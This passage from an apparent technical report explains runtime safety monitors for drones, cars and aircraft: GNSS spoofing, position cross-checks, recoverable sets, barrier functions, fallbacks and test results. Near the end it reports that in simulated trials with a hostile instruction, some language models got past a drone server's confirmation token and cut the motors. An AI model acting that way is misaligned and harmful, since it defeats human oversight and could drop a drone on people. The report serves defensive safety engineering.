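A lower threshold catches smaller faults but causes more false alerts. *Advanced RAIM* cites a design that allows false alerts in at most 4 of every million 15-second intervals, or about one false alert per thousand hours of flight.

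The test misses faulty measurements that agree with one another. In the two-measurement example, if both readings are 10 metres too high, their difference is unchanged and *t* stays near zero. The chapter calls faults that affect many satellites of one system "wide faults", and reports two cases in GLONASS, the Russian system. In one, successive adjustments to the clock reference left some satellites on one reference and the rest on another. In the worst case, a wide fault can shift the calculated position by any distance without making the measurements disagree.

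Aviation designers do not account for simultaneous constellation-wide faults in several satellite systems because they consider them too unlikely. That assumption concerns failures of the satellites and their control centres. Someone who transmits a consistent set of counterfeit signals can mislead the receiver even when every real satellite works correctly.

### Jamming and spoofing in 2025 and 2026

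Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, and spoofing replaces them with false ones. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) explains that crews usually notice jamming immediately because their equipment stops receiving. Spoofing can produce a false position without any warning in the cockpit. A conjunctive gate should refuse permission when signals are jammed, but spoofing can cause it to grant permission wrongly.

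IATA, the airlines' trade association, counts GPS losses in data recorded by its members' aircraft. The rate rose from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. IATA is still developing a measure of spoofing, the more dangerous kind of interference, so one can infer little about it from these rates.

Latvia's air navigation provider recorded 26 cases of GPS interference in 2022 and 1,276 in 2025, according to bb.lv's *GPS-помех над Латвией стало меньше, но проблема не исчезла* (2026). From January to October 2026 it recorded 848, 27.7% fewer than in the same months of 2025. The increase may therefore have stopped in some places, but EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, and EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic organisation, expect interference to persist for the foreseeable future, according to their *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations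 during GNSS Interferences* (2026).

Many interference events probably go unreported. Workshop slides from ICAO (2026), the United Nations' civil aviation agency, give a pilot reporting ratio of 2.6% to 8.1%. *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, from the congressional watchdog GAO, found that the U.S. FAA lacks the tools to detect interference as it happens and investigates only after someone reports it.

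The effects of interference can also persist after the aircraft leaves the affected area. ICAO's slides describe 397 transatlantic flights that were spoofed over the Black Sea. About 10% of them were still broadcasting the lowest integrity value for their position when they reached oceanic airspace. IATA found that receivers often need more than 30 minutes to recover. A monitor should therefore wait for evidence that the receiver has recovered before restoring permission, even if the vehicle has left the area. EASA and EUROCONTROL expect a future equipment standard to require receivers to recover once they are clear of the interference.

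### Comparing different sources of position

A consistent false signal can pass the receiver's own test, so the monitor needs a position from another source. An inertial unit can provide one by measuring acceleration and rotation, then adding up the movement from a known starting point. It needs no radio signal, but its errors grow over time. If an accelerometer reads 0.01 metres per second squared too high, the position is wrong by ½ × 0.01 × 60² = 18 metres after one minute.

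A camera can track features on the ground from one image to the next. This also measures movement from a starting point, so small errors accumulate. It fails in darkness, in fog or in front of a blank wall. A vehicle can instead match terrain heights or the local magnetic field to a stored map, which gives an absolute position. Amiri (2026), in *Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture*, notes that this matching requires a valid map, distinctive surroundings and a suitable starting estimate.

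The monitor subtracts one estimate from the other and raises an alert if the difference is larger than their normal errors can explain. Let *x* be the true position, *c* an error that both sources share, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ their separate errors. The difference is

(*x* + *c* + *e*₁) − (*x* + *c* + *e*₂) = *e*₁ − *e*₂

If two position sources share an error, it cancels out when they are compared, so the comparison cannot detect it, however large it is. Sources can share errors for ordinary reasons. An inertial unit may have taken its starting point from a satellite receiver that was already wrong, or two programs may use the same outdated map. A navigation filter may have blended the satellite position into an estimate that the designer believes is independent of it.

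Drift weakens the comparison further. If the inertial position may be wrong by 18 metres after a minute, the monitor has to allow a difference of at least 18 metres, so it can fail to detect a false satellite position within that distance.

### A safety cage for a self-driving car

In *A Safety Cage for Reliable GNSS and AI-based PNT*, Gomez, Griggio and colleagues built a monitor for a simulated car with two sources of position. About once a second, a satellite receiver supplies an absolute position and a protection level, which the true error should have only a 2 in a billion chance of exceeding. Five times a second, a vision program uses neural networks to find and match features in images from two front cameras, then calculates how far the car has moved.

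A supervisor combines the two. Its first part, the safety cage, gives each source a weight between 0 and 1. The second part is a Kalman filter, a standard method of merging noisy measurements, which uses these weights to calculate the final position. The cage starts with fixed conditions:

| Problem | Time window | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite protection level above a limit derived from the road's width | 3 s | Block the satellite position |
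| Frozen camera image | 2 s | Block the visual estimate |
| Unresponsive camera | 10 s | Block the visual estimate |
| Poor light | 3 s | Switch to a feature-finding method better suited to the dark |

Blocking a source sets its weight to zero. If the cage blocks both, it sends the vehicle's controller a critical alarm, because no trustworthy position remains.

If a source passes these conditions, the cage calculates its weight from recent trends. The satellite weight falls to one half when the protection level reaches 1.5 times its recent average, and nearly to zero at about 2.15 times. The visual weight is the lowest of three scores, for the number of features, the time needed to find them and the estimated uncertainty, so one bad score is enough to reduce it. No score can restore a source that the fixed conditions have blocked.

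Comparing the protection level with its own recent average works poorly when the level rises slowly, because the average rises with it and the weight hardly changes. Only the fixed limit can then stop the car from using the position. The protection level was also too pessimistic at the start of a run, so the team relied on its trend until it settled.

They tested the design in 360 simulated drives with different maps, latitudes, weather and routes. Each drive included one fault. A satellite fault restricted the available satellite systems and the number of visible satellites, while a camera fault turned the image black or froze it. The team compared the cage with each source alone and with a filter that used fixed weights. For each drive, they calculated the root-mean-square position error, which gives large errors extra weight:

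| Method | Median drive | Average of all drives | Worst drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety cage | 4.9 m | 8.5 m | 84 m |
| Fixed weights | 6.1 m | 23.4 m | 660 m |
| Satellite only | 20.1 m | 62.7 m | 3,140 m |
| Cameras only | 16.2 m | 68.3 m | 1,094 m |

The cage prevented many of the largest errors, though in the median drive it was only slightly more accurate than fixed weights. However, the highest median error for any single drive was 75 metres with the cage and 23 metres with fixed weights. The cameras alone also tracked short movements more accurately than the cage in the typical drive.

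Even the cage's median result of 4.9 metres is more than the width of a typical traffic lane, so this position alone could not keep a car in its lane. The results may also be somewhat optimistic, because the team tuned the cage on some of the test scenarios.

The tests do not show how the cage would respond to spoofing, because the satellite faults removed signals but did not add false ones. A counterfeit signal could leave the receiver's protection level low, and none of the conditions or weights that Gomez and colleagues list compares the satellite position directly with the visual one. The combined position also has no protection level yet for a monitor to compare with an alert limit. The team plans to add a protection level and an inertial unit.

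### What else fails with the position

Several of a vehicle's protections use the same position estimate. IATA lists terrain warnings, collision avoidance, position reports to other aircraft and runway-overrun protection among the airliner systems that interference can disable or mislead. A commercial pilot interviewed for *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) said that pilots sometimes have to switch off false terrain alarms.

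Amiri's simulations show how far a drone's position can drift without satellite navigation. The simulated drone, a 0.65-kilogram model called Phoenix, flew 2,385 metres from a known starting point near Boulder, Colorado. It estimated its movement from inertial sensors, a magnetometer, a barometer and an airspeed sensor. In three flights, it landed 21.61, 7.27 and 31.62 metres from its destination. A landing within 25 metres counted as successful, so the third flight failed.

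None of these sensors measured horizontal position. The magnetometer corrected the heading and the barometer corrected the altitude, but calculating ground speed from airspeed also requires the wind velocity. If a drone relied on airspeed and a wind estimate that was wrong by 0.1 metres per second, its position estimate would be off by 40 metres after 400 seconds. Amiri did not establish how much the wind contributed to the actual errors.

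In the third flight, the position error passed 10 metres after 247 seconds and 20 metres after 360. At 401 seconds, the drone's position estimate put it 0.5 metres from the destination, but it was 24 metres away. It then descended and landed normally. By its own estimate it was 6.42 metres from the destination, well within the 25-metre limit, but it was 31.62 metres away.

The system's internal checks did not reveal the problem. All 4,455 control cycles passed 14 checks, including checks on timing and data identity. The drone also compared its predicted movement with its later estimates, and 95% of the differences were below 1.4 centimetres. The 95% limit for the true position error was 26.91 metres, about 2,000 times larger. The prediction and the later estimate had the same drift, which cancelled out when the program subtracted one from the other.

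A valid protection level could have prevented the landing. The true error was already 26.35 metres when the drone began to descend, so the protection level should have been above the 25-metre limit by then. Amiri's system did not calculate a protection level. Three simulated flights under different conditions are too few to estimate how often such a landing would happen. The tests also switched satellite navigation off instead of simulating jamming or spoofing.

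An error of this size would also defeat the geofence in the earlier example, where the monitor has to act 13 metres from the boundary. If the drone is 29.7 metres further out than its position estimate, it is already 16.7 metres outside the boundary when the monitor acts. Returning home would not help, because the drone would navigate by the same estimate and could miss its launch pad by 30 metres or more. The designer therefore needs a fallback that works without a reliable position.

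## Checking that the vehicle can still be brought to safety

Suppose the delivery drone's position estimate is exact, and the drone is 10 metres inside its geofence but flying towards the fence at 15 metres per second. It is still within its safety envelope, but at that speed it will reach the fence in two-thirds of a second, and it cannot brake hard enough to stop in time. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not crashed yet, but it will in about a hundredth of a second, whatever the driver does. A monitor that tests only whether the vehicle is safe now will act too late in both cases.

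### The recoverable set and the switching rule

The recoverable set contains only states from which the fallback controller can still keep the vehicle inside its safety envelope, so it excludes the drone 10 metres from the fence. The recovery must also end in a state the vehicle can maintain, such as hovering, standing still or flying in a circle.

The set of recoverable states depends on the fallback controller as well as the vehicle. A fallback that brakes gently can recover a drone from fewer states than one that brakes hard, so the monitor has to intervene earlier.

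In each cycle, the monitor applies the Simplex test to *x*′, the state that the proposed command would lead to by the next decision:

use the primary controller's command if *x*′ is in the recoverable set; otherwise use the fallback controller's

The monitor tests the predicted state because a recoverable state can be followed by an unrecoverable one. If the vehicle starts in the recoverable set and the predictions are correct, a working fallback is always available. The proof of safety depends on this.

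### Stopping distance and the geofence margin

For a vehicle that can stop, the boundary of the recoverable set follows from the formula used earlier for the warehouse robot:

distance = *v* × delay + *v*²/(2 × braking) + margin

Suppose the drone flies at 15 metres per second, takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It travels 4.5 metres before braking and 18.75 metres while braking, so it needs 23.3 metres to stop, excluding any safety margin. Another 0.2 seconds of delay adds 3 metres. At half the speed, the drone needs only 6.9 metres, because the braking distance falls to a quarter.

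A geofence margin also has to cover the position error. If the protection level is 6 metres, the drone may be 6 metres closer to the fence than it calculates, so the monitor has to act at an estimated distance of 29.3 metres. Errors in speed and braking increase the distance further:

| Worst case that the monitor allows for | Distance needed at a measured 15 m/s |
|---|---|
| No errors | 23.3 m |
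| Delay of 0.5 s instead of 0.3 s | 26.3 m |
| True speed 1 m/s higher than measured | 26.1 m |
| Braking of 5 m/s² instead of 6 m/s², for example in a tailwind | 27.0 m |
| Position wrong by 6 m | 29.3 m |
| All four together | 39.6 m |

Uncertainty therefore shrinks the set of states the monitor can permit. At an estimated 20 metres from the fence, a drone could fly towards it at up to 13.8 metres per second with perfect information, but only 8.6 metres per second with all four errors.

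Few vehicles have a boundary this simple. An aircraft that turns, climbs and rolls at once needs a more general method, and engineers have three main ones.

### Sets calculated in advance

Engineers can calculate the recoverable set before the vehicle moves, so the monitor only has to look up whether the current state is in it. They need a model of the vehicle, its limits and the range of conditions it will meet. Exact calculation becomes impractical as the number of quantities describing the vehicle grows, so they usually use a smaller set that they can prove safe. The monitor then intervenes in some states from which the vehicle could have recovered.

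Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, applied this method to a wheeled robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. They divided the possible curvatures of the path into narrow ranges and calculated a set for each:

1. A program takes a block of possible starting states, each a combination of sideways error and heading error.
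2. It calculates bounds on every path the robot could follow from that block under the fallback controller.
3. If all the paths stay within the 1-metre limit and reach a small, stable region around the intended path within 3.5 seconds, the program adds the block to the set.
4. Otherwise it splits the block and tries again with the pieces, up to a fixed number of splits.

During operation, the robot estimates the curvature ahead. If the estimate covers several ranges, the monitor permits only states that belong to the set for every one of those ranges. A less precise estimate covers more ranges, so fewer states are permitted.

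The advance calculation took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the fallback controller. On the robot, each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, within the 50-millisecond control period.

However, the sets were valid only for the model, which left out wheel slip, motor delays and limits on acceleration. In 4,000 idealised simulations with deliberate steering faults, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from its path, although the monitor looked ahead by just one control period. With the same setting, the real robot strayed by up to 11.4 metres. Looking ahead by 0.5 seconds reduced the largest deviation to 1.11 metres, slightly over the limit, and 0.75 seconds kept it below 0.69 metres in every test. Jäger and colleagues thus restored the limit by tuning the monitor on the real robot, and their proof does not cover that adjustment.

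### Reachability calculated during operation

The monitor can instead do the calculation while the vehicle moves, using only the current situation. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) did this with one-tenth-scale racing cars in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*. Their monitor calculates the reachable set, which contains every state the car could reach over a short period under the proposed command, given the uncertainty in its measurements and model. It calculates a similar set for an opposing car, assuming that the opponent keeps its speed and direction. If the car's set overlaps an obstacle or the opponent's set, a safety controller designed to avoid collisions takes over.

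The method works with any primary controller, because the monitor needs only the controller's command. But it depends on the assumption about how the opponent will move. If a full-sized car ahead brakes at 6 metres per second squared, after one second it is 3 metres short of where the monitor predicted. The period also has to be long enough for the safety controller to avoid the collision after it takes over.

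Computing time is the main limitation. The monitor has to enclose the reachable set in simple shapes such as boxes. An upright box around a tilted shape has empty corners, and the next step of the calculation treats those corners as places the car might be. The computed set therefore grows faster than the real uncertainty, and the monitor intervenes too early. More flexible shapes reduce this growth but take longer to compute, and the monitor can't use a result that arrives after the deadline.

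A version that needs less computation simulates only the fallback manoeuvre from the predicted state. In the approach Hobbs and colleagues describe, the monitor accepts the state if the simulated path stays within the limits and ends in a set of states that engineers have already shown to be safe, such as hovering clear of obstacles. When the surroundings change, the monitor only has to update the simulation. However, a longer simulation is more sensitive to errors in the starting state. The simulation also checks the path only at separate points. A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 1.5 metres between points 0.1 seconds apart, so it could clip a corner that the simulation misses.

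### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function gives each state a number, *h*, that is positive inside the permitted set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The monitor accepts a command *u* only if

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*

where d*h*/d*t* is how fast *h* would change under that command and *γ* is a positive constant that the designer chooses. Far inside the set, *h* may fall quickly. As it approaches zero, it must fall more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all.

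For the drone approaching its fence, let *d* be the distance to the fence and *a* the maximum braking. Ignoring delay and position error, a suitable function is the distance left over after braking:

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*)

If *u* is the acceleration towards the fence, the condition becomes

*u* ≤ *a*(*γh*/*v* − 1)

With *v* = 15 metres per second, *a* = 6 metres per second squared and *γ* = 1 per second, a drone 40 metres from the fence may accelerate towards it at up to 2.5 metres per second squared. At 30 metres it has to brake at 1.5 metres per second squared or more, and at 18.75 metres it has to brake fully.

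Like the correcting filters described earlier, the monitor then uses the command closest to the planner's that meets this condition. Suppose the planner's command at 30 metres is to brake by 0.5 and accelerate sideways by 2. The monitor raises the braking to 1.5 and leaves the sideways acceleration unchanged, because moving parallel to the fence does not change *h*.

Finding a suitable *h* is the hard part, because the condition must never require more than the motors or brakes can deliver, and nobody has a general method for complex vehicles. Jäger and colleagues write that choosing the closest command is quick when the command appears linearly in the vehicle's equations. For other vehicles, it can be hard to guarantee that the calculation finishes in time.

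| Method | What engineers must supply | Work during operation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets calculated in advance | Model, limits and full range of conditions | A lookup | Often too cautious, and valid only for the conditions covered |
| Reachability during operation | Model, current measurements and assumptions about others | Heavy | May miss its deadline or overestimate the reachable set |
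| Control barrier functions | Model and a valid function *h* | A small optimisation in each cycle | *h* is hard to find, and several conditions may conflict |

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes flying into the ground as the leading cause of F-16 fatalities. The US Air Force's Auto GCAS takes over when the predicted recovery path is about to meet the terrain.

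A predicted recovery accounts for speed and direction as well as height, so the system can avoid interrupting pilots who are safely flying level near the ground and still intervene much higher up when an aircraft is diving. A trigger based on height alone would have to be set high enough for the steepest dive, and would then interrupt the pilots flying low and level.

The 2016 rescue shows how late such a system acts. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the instructor first told the unconscious student to recover as his aircraft passed 12,500 feet, and again at 11,000. Auto GCAS began the recovery at about the time of the third call, at 9,000 feet. The aircraft was losing more than 900 feet a second on average, so acting two seconds earlier would have saved at least 1,800 feet. But a system set to act that early would also make more needless recoveries when pilots were diving on purpose and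 about to pull up themselves.

### Flight tests on the VISTA F-16

Auto GCAS takes over completely for a few seconds. Singletary and colleagues wanted a pilot to be able to fly along a limit for longer and keep some control. They tested their design, called Guardrails, on the VISTA, an F-16 modified for research, in September 2024. It enforced three kinds of limit:

- a load on the pilot of between 0.2 and 4 times the force of gravity (0.2 to 4 g)
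- an altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet in the altitude test
- a geofence.

The fallback manoeuvre is a level turn through 180 degrees, which takes the aircraft away from the fence without changing its altitude. In each cycle, Guardrails simulates this turn from the current state with a simplified model of the aircraft. It finds the smallest margin to any limit along the way, checks that the aircraft completes the turn, and combines the results into one safety value, *h*. It then blends the pilot's command with the fallback's:

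command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × fallback command

*λ* = e<sup>−*βh*</sup> when *h* is positive, and 1 otherwise

The constant *β* sets how quickly the fallback takes over near a limit. If *β* is 1, the fallback has 5% of the control at *h* = 3, 37% at *h* = 1 and all of it at *h* = 0. The design draws on the theory of barrier functions but avoids the optimisation, which would be slow for a model with this many variables.

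The aircraft needs room to turn, just as the drone needs room to stop. The turn's radius is *v*²/(*g* tan *φ*), where *v* is the speed, *φ* the bank angle and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. The pilot feels a load of 1/cos *φ*, measured in multiples of *g*. At 200 metres per second, a turn at the 4 g limit has a radius of about 1.1 kilometres. If the limit were 2 g, the radius would be about 2.4 kilometres and the fallback would have to start much further from the fence.

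The team completed all 14 planned tests in five flights. The pilot tried to break the limits, for example by diving towards the fence and the altitude floor at the same time, or repeatedly banking towards the fence over ten minutes. The aircraft never crossed the fence or the altitude limits. It exceeded the load limits by fractions of a g because Guardrails limited the commanded load, but the aircraft overshot the command. The simplified model did not include this overshoot. A margin on the command would probably keep the load within its limits.

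Guardrails also began to act fairly far above the floor, and the aircraft bounced gently up and down when the pilot kept pushing against the floor. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and none of the limits covered this. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on the aircraft's pitch and its angle to the airflow.

These demanding tests on a real jet show that the design can work against a determined pilot, but not how it copes with strong winds, bad position data or damage. Singletary co-founded and runs 3Laws, which develops safety software for robots, so tests by an independent team would add confidence.

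### Chattering, excessive caution and conflicting limits

The bouncing near the altitude floor is a mild form of chattering, the rapid switching at the boundary described earlier. One remedy, hysteresis, is to return control only at a wider margin. For example, a drone's fallback might take over 30 metres from the fence and hand back control at 35. Jäger and colleagues return control only after the robot is well inside a small region around its path. They tried three region sizes and found no consistent difference, probably because even the largest was far from the switching boundary.

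Blending the pilot's and the fallback's commands avoids sudden switches, but the result can be unsafe even when both commands are safe. If the pilot steers left around a tower and the fallback steers right, an equal blend sends the vehicle straight at it. Guardrails limits this danger by giving the fallback full control at the boundary. Giving the fallback more control earlier would also reduce the bouncing, but Singletary and colleagues chose not to because they wanted the pilot to keep as much authority as possible near the limits.

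A monitor can give the primary controller more freedom if it has a choice of fallbacks. Jäger and colleagues gave their robot a slow fallback that could recover from more states and a faster one that recovered sooner. The monitor can switch fallbacks only if the new one recovers faster, so the robot cannot alternate between the two. In simulation the gain was small. The primary controller could stray 0.44 metres on average before the monitor took over, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres for either fallback alone. But when the monitor looked ahead by 0.5 seconds, the real robot broke the 1-metre safety limit only when it had both fallbacks.

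Limits can also conflict. Suppose the drone must brake at 3 metres per second squared or more to avoid crossing the fence, but another drone is following so closely that braking at more than 1 would cause a collision. No command satisfies both limits, and a filter that checks only the present moment may detect the conflict too late to avoid it.

Guardrails addresses the problem by requiring one fallback manoeuvre to satisfy all the limits. As long as the simulated turn stays within both the fence and the altitude limits, at least one acceptable command remains. The designer still has to put the margins on a common scale before taking the smallest, because 300 feet of altitude and 10 seconds to the fence are not comparable. A poor choice of scale would make the fallback take over too early for one limit and too late for another.

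### Obstacles that the primary controller misses

A monitor can calculate a stopping distance only for obstacles that it knows about. If it relies on the same neural network as the primary controller, both will miss the same pedestrian. An earlier design called Perception Simplex therefore gives the monitor its own detector, which uses lidar (distance measurement with laser light) and ordinary geometry. Under stated conditions, it is certain to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

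*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the program. This sets a speed limit. If *k* were 0.02 and *b* 0.2 metres, the detector would be certain to find a 1-metre obstacle up to 40 metres away. A car with the delay and braking of the drone above could stop in that distance from 20 metres per second. For an obstacle half a metre high, the guaranteed distance falls to 15 metres and the safe speed to about 12.

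Perception Simplex makes an emergency stop for any nearby obstacle that the primary controller has missed, even one in another lane. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, try to reduce these needless stops with two exchanges of information:

- The monitor tells the primary controller about the missed obstacle and lets it propose a new path. If the new path fails the safety check too, the car brakes.
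- The monitor uses the primary controller's lane detection. It brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for those in adjacent lanes, and ignores those further away.

Safety standards usually forbid the monitor from using unverified information of this kind. Bansal and colleagues allow it only if the lane detector and the obstacle detector do not use each other's results, so that a failure of the obstacle detector alone cannot mislead the monitor. They also forbid the monitor from using any program that feeds the obstacle detector, because one fault in that program could disable both the obstacle detector and the monitor.

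They tested the lane exchange in simulation, with ten runs for each design and a deliberate failure to detect a parked obstacle:

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle close by in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Primary controller alone | Collided in all 10 runs | Completed all 10 |
| Perception Simplex | Stopped safely in all 10 | Completed 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | Stopped safely in all 10 | Completed 7 of 10 |

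The primary controller in this test could not accept new information about obstacles, so the team tested replanning separately with a different driving program. The car got past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs. No test combined the two exchanges.

The guarantee assumes that obstacles stand still, sensors work and lane detection is correct. Bansal and colleagues defend the last assumption by pointing out that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway. That is true, but relying on lane detection removes a protection when the lane and obstacle detectors both fail. Suppose the lane error alone causes an accident 20% of the time, the missed obstacle causes one 90% of the time if nothing intervenes, and the lane error makes the monitor miss the obstacle half the time. By their formulas, the risk is then 20% with Perception Simplex, 56% with Synergistic Simplex and 92% with no monitor. The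 two detectors may also share a camera or lidar, so one bad input could cause both failures. Accepting this risk to avoid unnecessary emergency stops is more attractive on a motorway, where such stops are themselves dangerous, than on a quiet street at low speed.

### Whether the rest of the mission is still possible

A vehicle that can stop at every moment may still be heading for failure. The delivery drone, for example, may be well inside its fence and clear of obstacles but too far away to return on its remaining battery. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, extend the monitor to cover such cases. They define a mission by its required checkpoints, goal, restricted areas and remaining fuel. The monitor predicts the car's state several steps ahead under the proposed command and rejects the command if any predicted state is unsafe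 or makes the mission impossible. A fallback controller then slows the car and keeps it in its lane.

They tested the monitor in a simple motorway simulator by adding faults to the planner's commands, such as skipping a checkpoint or entering a restricted area. Each design drove 108 runs:

| Monitor | Missions completed | Runs that entered a restricted area |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 31% |
| Simplex, vehicle safety only | 44% | 31% |
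| Prediction of vehicle safety only | 48% | 31% |
| Prediction of vehicle safety and mission | 73% | 15% |

The monitors that check only vehicle safety detected no mission faults, since skipping a checkpoint causes no collision. In a smaller test with a learned driving program, the full monitor raised completion from 28% to 75% of 36 runs. The faults closely matched the rules the monitor checks, so the improvement would probably be smaller with unanticipated faults.

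When the monitor checked one step ahead, the car completed 52% of missions and the fallback took over about 17 times per run. Checking four steps ahead raised completion to 72% and reduced takeovers to about five per run, while checking eight steps ahead brought almost no further improvement. When the planner had no faults, the four-step monitor rejected 8% of acceptable commands.

The fallback had taken over in all 30 runs that still failed. Of these runs, 24 involved a vehicle safety failure and 21 took place in dense traffic. The monitor detected the mission fault late or not at all in only nine. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the fallback now limits the system more than the monitor does. The fallback slows the car and keeps it in its lane, which cannot bring it back to a checkpoint across heavy traffic.

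## Choosing a fallback that works after the failure

When the delivery drone's monitor withdraws permission, something has usually failed, so the designer must choose a fallback that does not depend on what failed. For example, a drone that can no longer determine its position cannot navigate home. If someone may have altered the drone's main computer, that computer should not control the landing.

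### What each fallback needs

To apply the rule, the designer first lists what each fallback depends on. For a drone with rotors, the list looks roughly like this:

| Fallback | Position | Link | Energy | Software | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Its own position, or it drifts with the wind | None to hover, but an operator may have to end the hold | Hovering power throughout | Flight and position control | Until the battery nears its reserve |
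| Return | Its own and the launch site's, all the way | None | Enough for the trip, including any headwind | Flight control and navigation | Often several minutes |
| Land at once | Height; horizontal position only to choose the spot | None | Enough for the descent | Flight control | About a minute |
| End the flight | None to cut the motors, but needed to know what is below | None if the drone can trigger it | Almost none | A separate cut-off circuit | Seconds |

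The designer can then compare these needs with each of the five checks. For a car, stopping takes the place of landing.

| Failed check | Hold | Return | Land or stop | End the flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command authority | Works | Works if someone approved it in advance | Works over clear ground | Unnecessary |
| Software integrity | Needs a separate fallback controller | Needs a separate fallback controller | Needs a separate fallback controller | Works through a separate cut-off |
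| Evidence age | Works if the position is fresh | Works if the position is fresh | Works if the height is fresh | Last resort |
| Navigation | Drifts | May miss the launch site | Works with a separate height sensor, but cannot choose the spot | Last resort, because the ground below is uncertain |
| Safety envelope | Works if there is room to stop | Works if the route is clear and the battery sufficient | Works if the space below is clear | Last resort |

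Landing needs the least working equipment of the three controlled fallbacks, but it may bring the drone down on a road or among people. Holding and returning are gentler but need more equipment to be working. If the software check fails, all three depend on whether a separate controller was installed well before the flight.

### Keeping recovery commands outside the gate

A gate that refuses every command when a result is unknown is dangerous while a drone is flying. If a loss of telemetry (the readings the drone sends back) blocked all commands, the operator could not order a landing, and the drone might stay up until its battery ran out.

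*An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes a server that passes commands from a language model to a drone and treats the model as untrusted. When telemetry is stale or missing, the server rejects commands that add energy or commit the drone to new motion, such as arming, takeoff, navigation and starting a mission. Landing, returning, holding and the emergency stop stay available.

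The server normally requires confirmation before a dangerous command. It replies with a one-time token and a description of the consequences, and the client has to send the command again with the token. An emergency landing or return skips this step to avoid delaying recovery. Cutting the motors requires the token, because a drone in the air would fall. Trials showed that one option of the emergency stop cut the motors without a token, although another command with the same effect required one. Ramos Silva and Burke have since fixed this.

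In simulated trials with a hostile instruction, some models got past the token by requesting it, sending it back and cutting the motors. Only the fixed limits on altitude, speed and area held in every case. Exemptions for recovery should therefore be few, and none should let a misled planner drop the drone. In a separate safety test, the server handled all 29 cases as intended, but its developers wrote the cases and ran them in simulation.

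A command can be available and still not work. If telemetry is stale at the server but the drone still has an accurate position estimate, returning is reasonable. If the drone has lost its position estimate, returning and holding are both wrong choices, even though the server permits them. An onboard system therefore has to choose between the fallbacks.

### NASA's tests of ranked fallbacks

Ancel, Moore and colleagues, in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, tried this on an eight-rotor drone at NASA's Langley Research Center. Monitors separate from the autopilot watched for hazards, and each hazard had a fallback with a rank:

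| Hazard | Failure level in the tests | Fallback | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation loss | 6 satellites; 10 m of horizontal uncertainty | Land at once | 1 |
| Low battery | Less than 200 s of flight left | Land at once | 1 |
| Lost pilot radio link | Control signal below its minimum | Fly to an assigned landing point | 2 |
| Obstacle | Closer than 50 feet (15 m) | Hover | 3 |

When a loss of control was possible, the system weighed the likelihood of a crash against the expected harm to people below. Depending on the result, it did nothing, flew to the assigned landing point or landed at once.

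If several hazards occurred together, the system chose the fallback with the highest rank. A small program then checked whether the autopilot could carry it out. The program allowed an immediate landing from any state, but it allowed a hover only with healthy position and velocity data. Flying to a landing point required that data and valid coordinates. Landing immediately after navigation loss follows the rule because it is the only one of the three fallbacks that the program allowed without healthy position data.

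The team first made 61 flights in which the system only logged its choices, and then 54 in which it could change the autopilot's mode. The buildings and crowds were virtual. In one flight, the drone was in a narrow gap between two buildings, over a dense crowd. The walls triggered a recommendation to hover and the crowd triggered one to land, and the system began to land. In another flight, the drone headed for its assigned landing point although a building was less than 50 feet away.

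Both decisions followed the ranking, but the highest-ranked fallback may do nothing about the other hazard, or may make it worse. Flying to a landing point does not by itself avoid a nearby building, and landing at once could bring a drone down among the people it is supposed to protect. A safer method would first rule out every fallback that depends on something that has failed or would worsen another hazard, then rank the rest. For example, if a drone has lost both its radio link and its position, this method would rule out returning and leave landing as an option.

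Sometimes every fallback will be ruled out, so the designer has to choose the least harmful one in advance. One of the NASA monitors helped by continuously predicting where the drone would fall if it lost all power. If the predicted path crossed a boundary, the monitor triggered a landing while the drone could still control its descent.

The flights are better evidence about choosing a fallback than about carrying one out. The team did not set out to test what the autopilot did after each change of mode, and the pilot then took over, flew past the hazard and restarted the mission. All the fallbacks were modes of the autopilot itself, so a serious fault in it could have disabled them all at once. Ancel and colleagues note that a full design would include an independent controller for this case.

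In one unplanned event, a telemetry signal weakened briefly, and the autopilot's own failsafe sent the drone towards a landing point just as it was approaching a virtual building. The autopilot and the NASA system could each change the flight mode, so a designer has to decide which takes priority. The team was studying the similar problem of coordinating its system with one that avoids other aircraft.

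### Leaving a hold

The NASA design made it harder to resume the mission than to abandon it. Before the autopilot could return to its flight plan, it needed healthy position and velocity data, valid waypoints and the pilot's permission, which the pilot gave with the throttle. After the telemetry signal weakened, the pilot kept the drone hovering for about a minute until the signal recovered. The pilot reconnected the NASA system only after the drone had flown back to the centre of its route.

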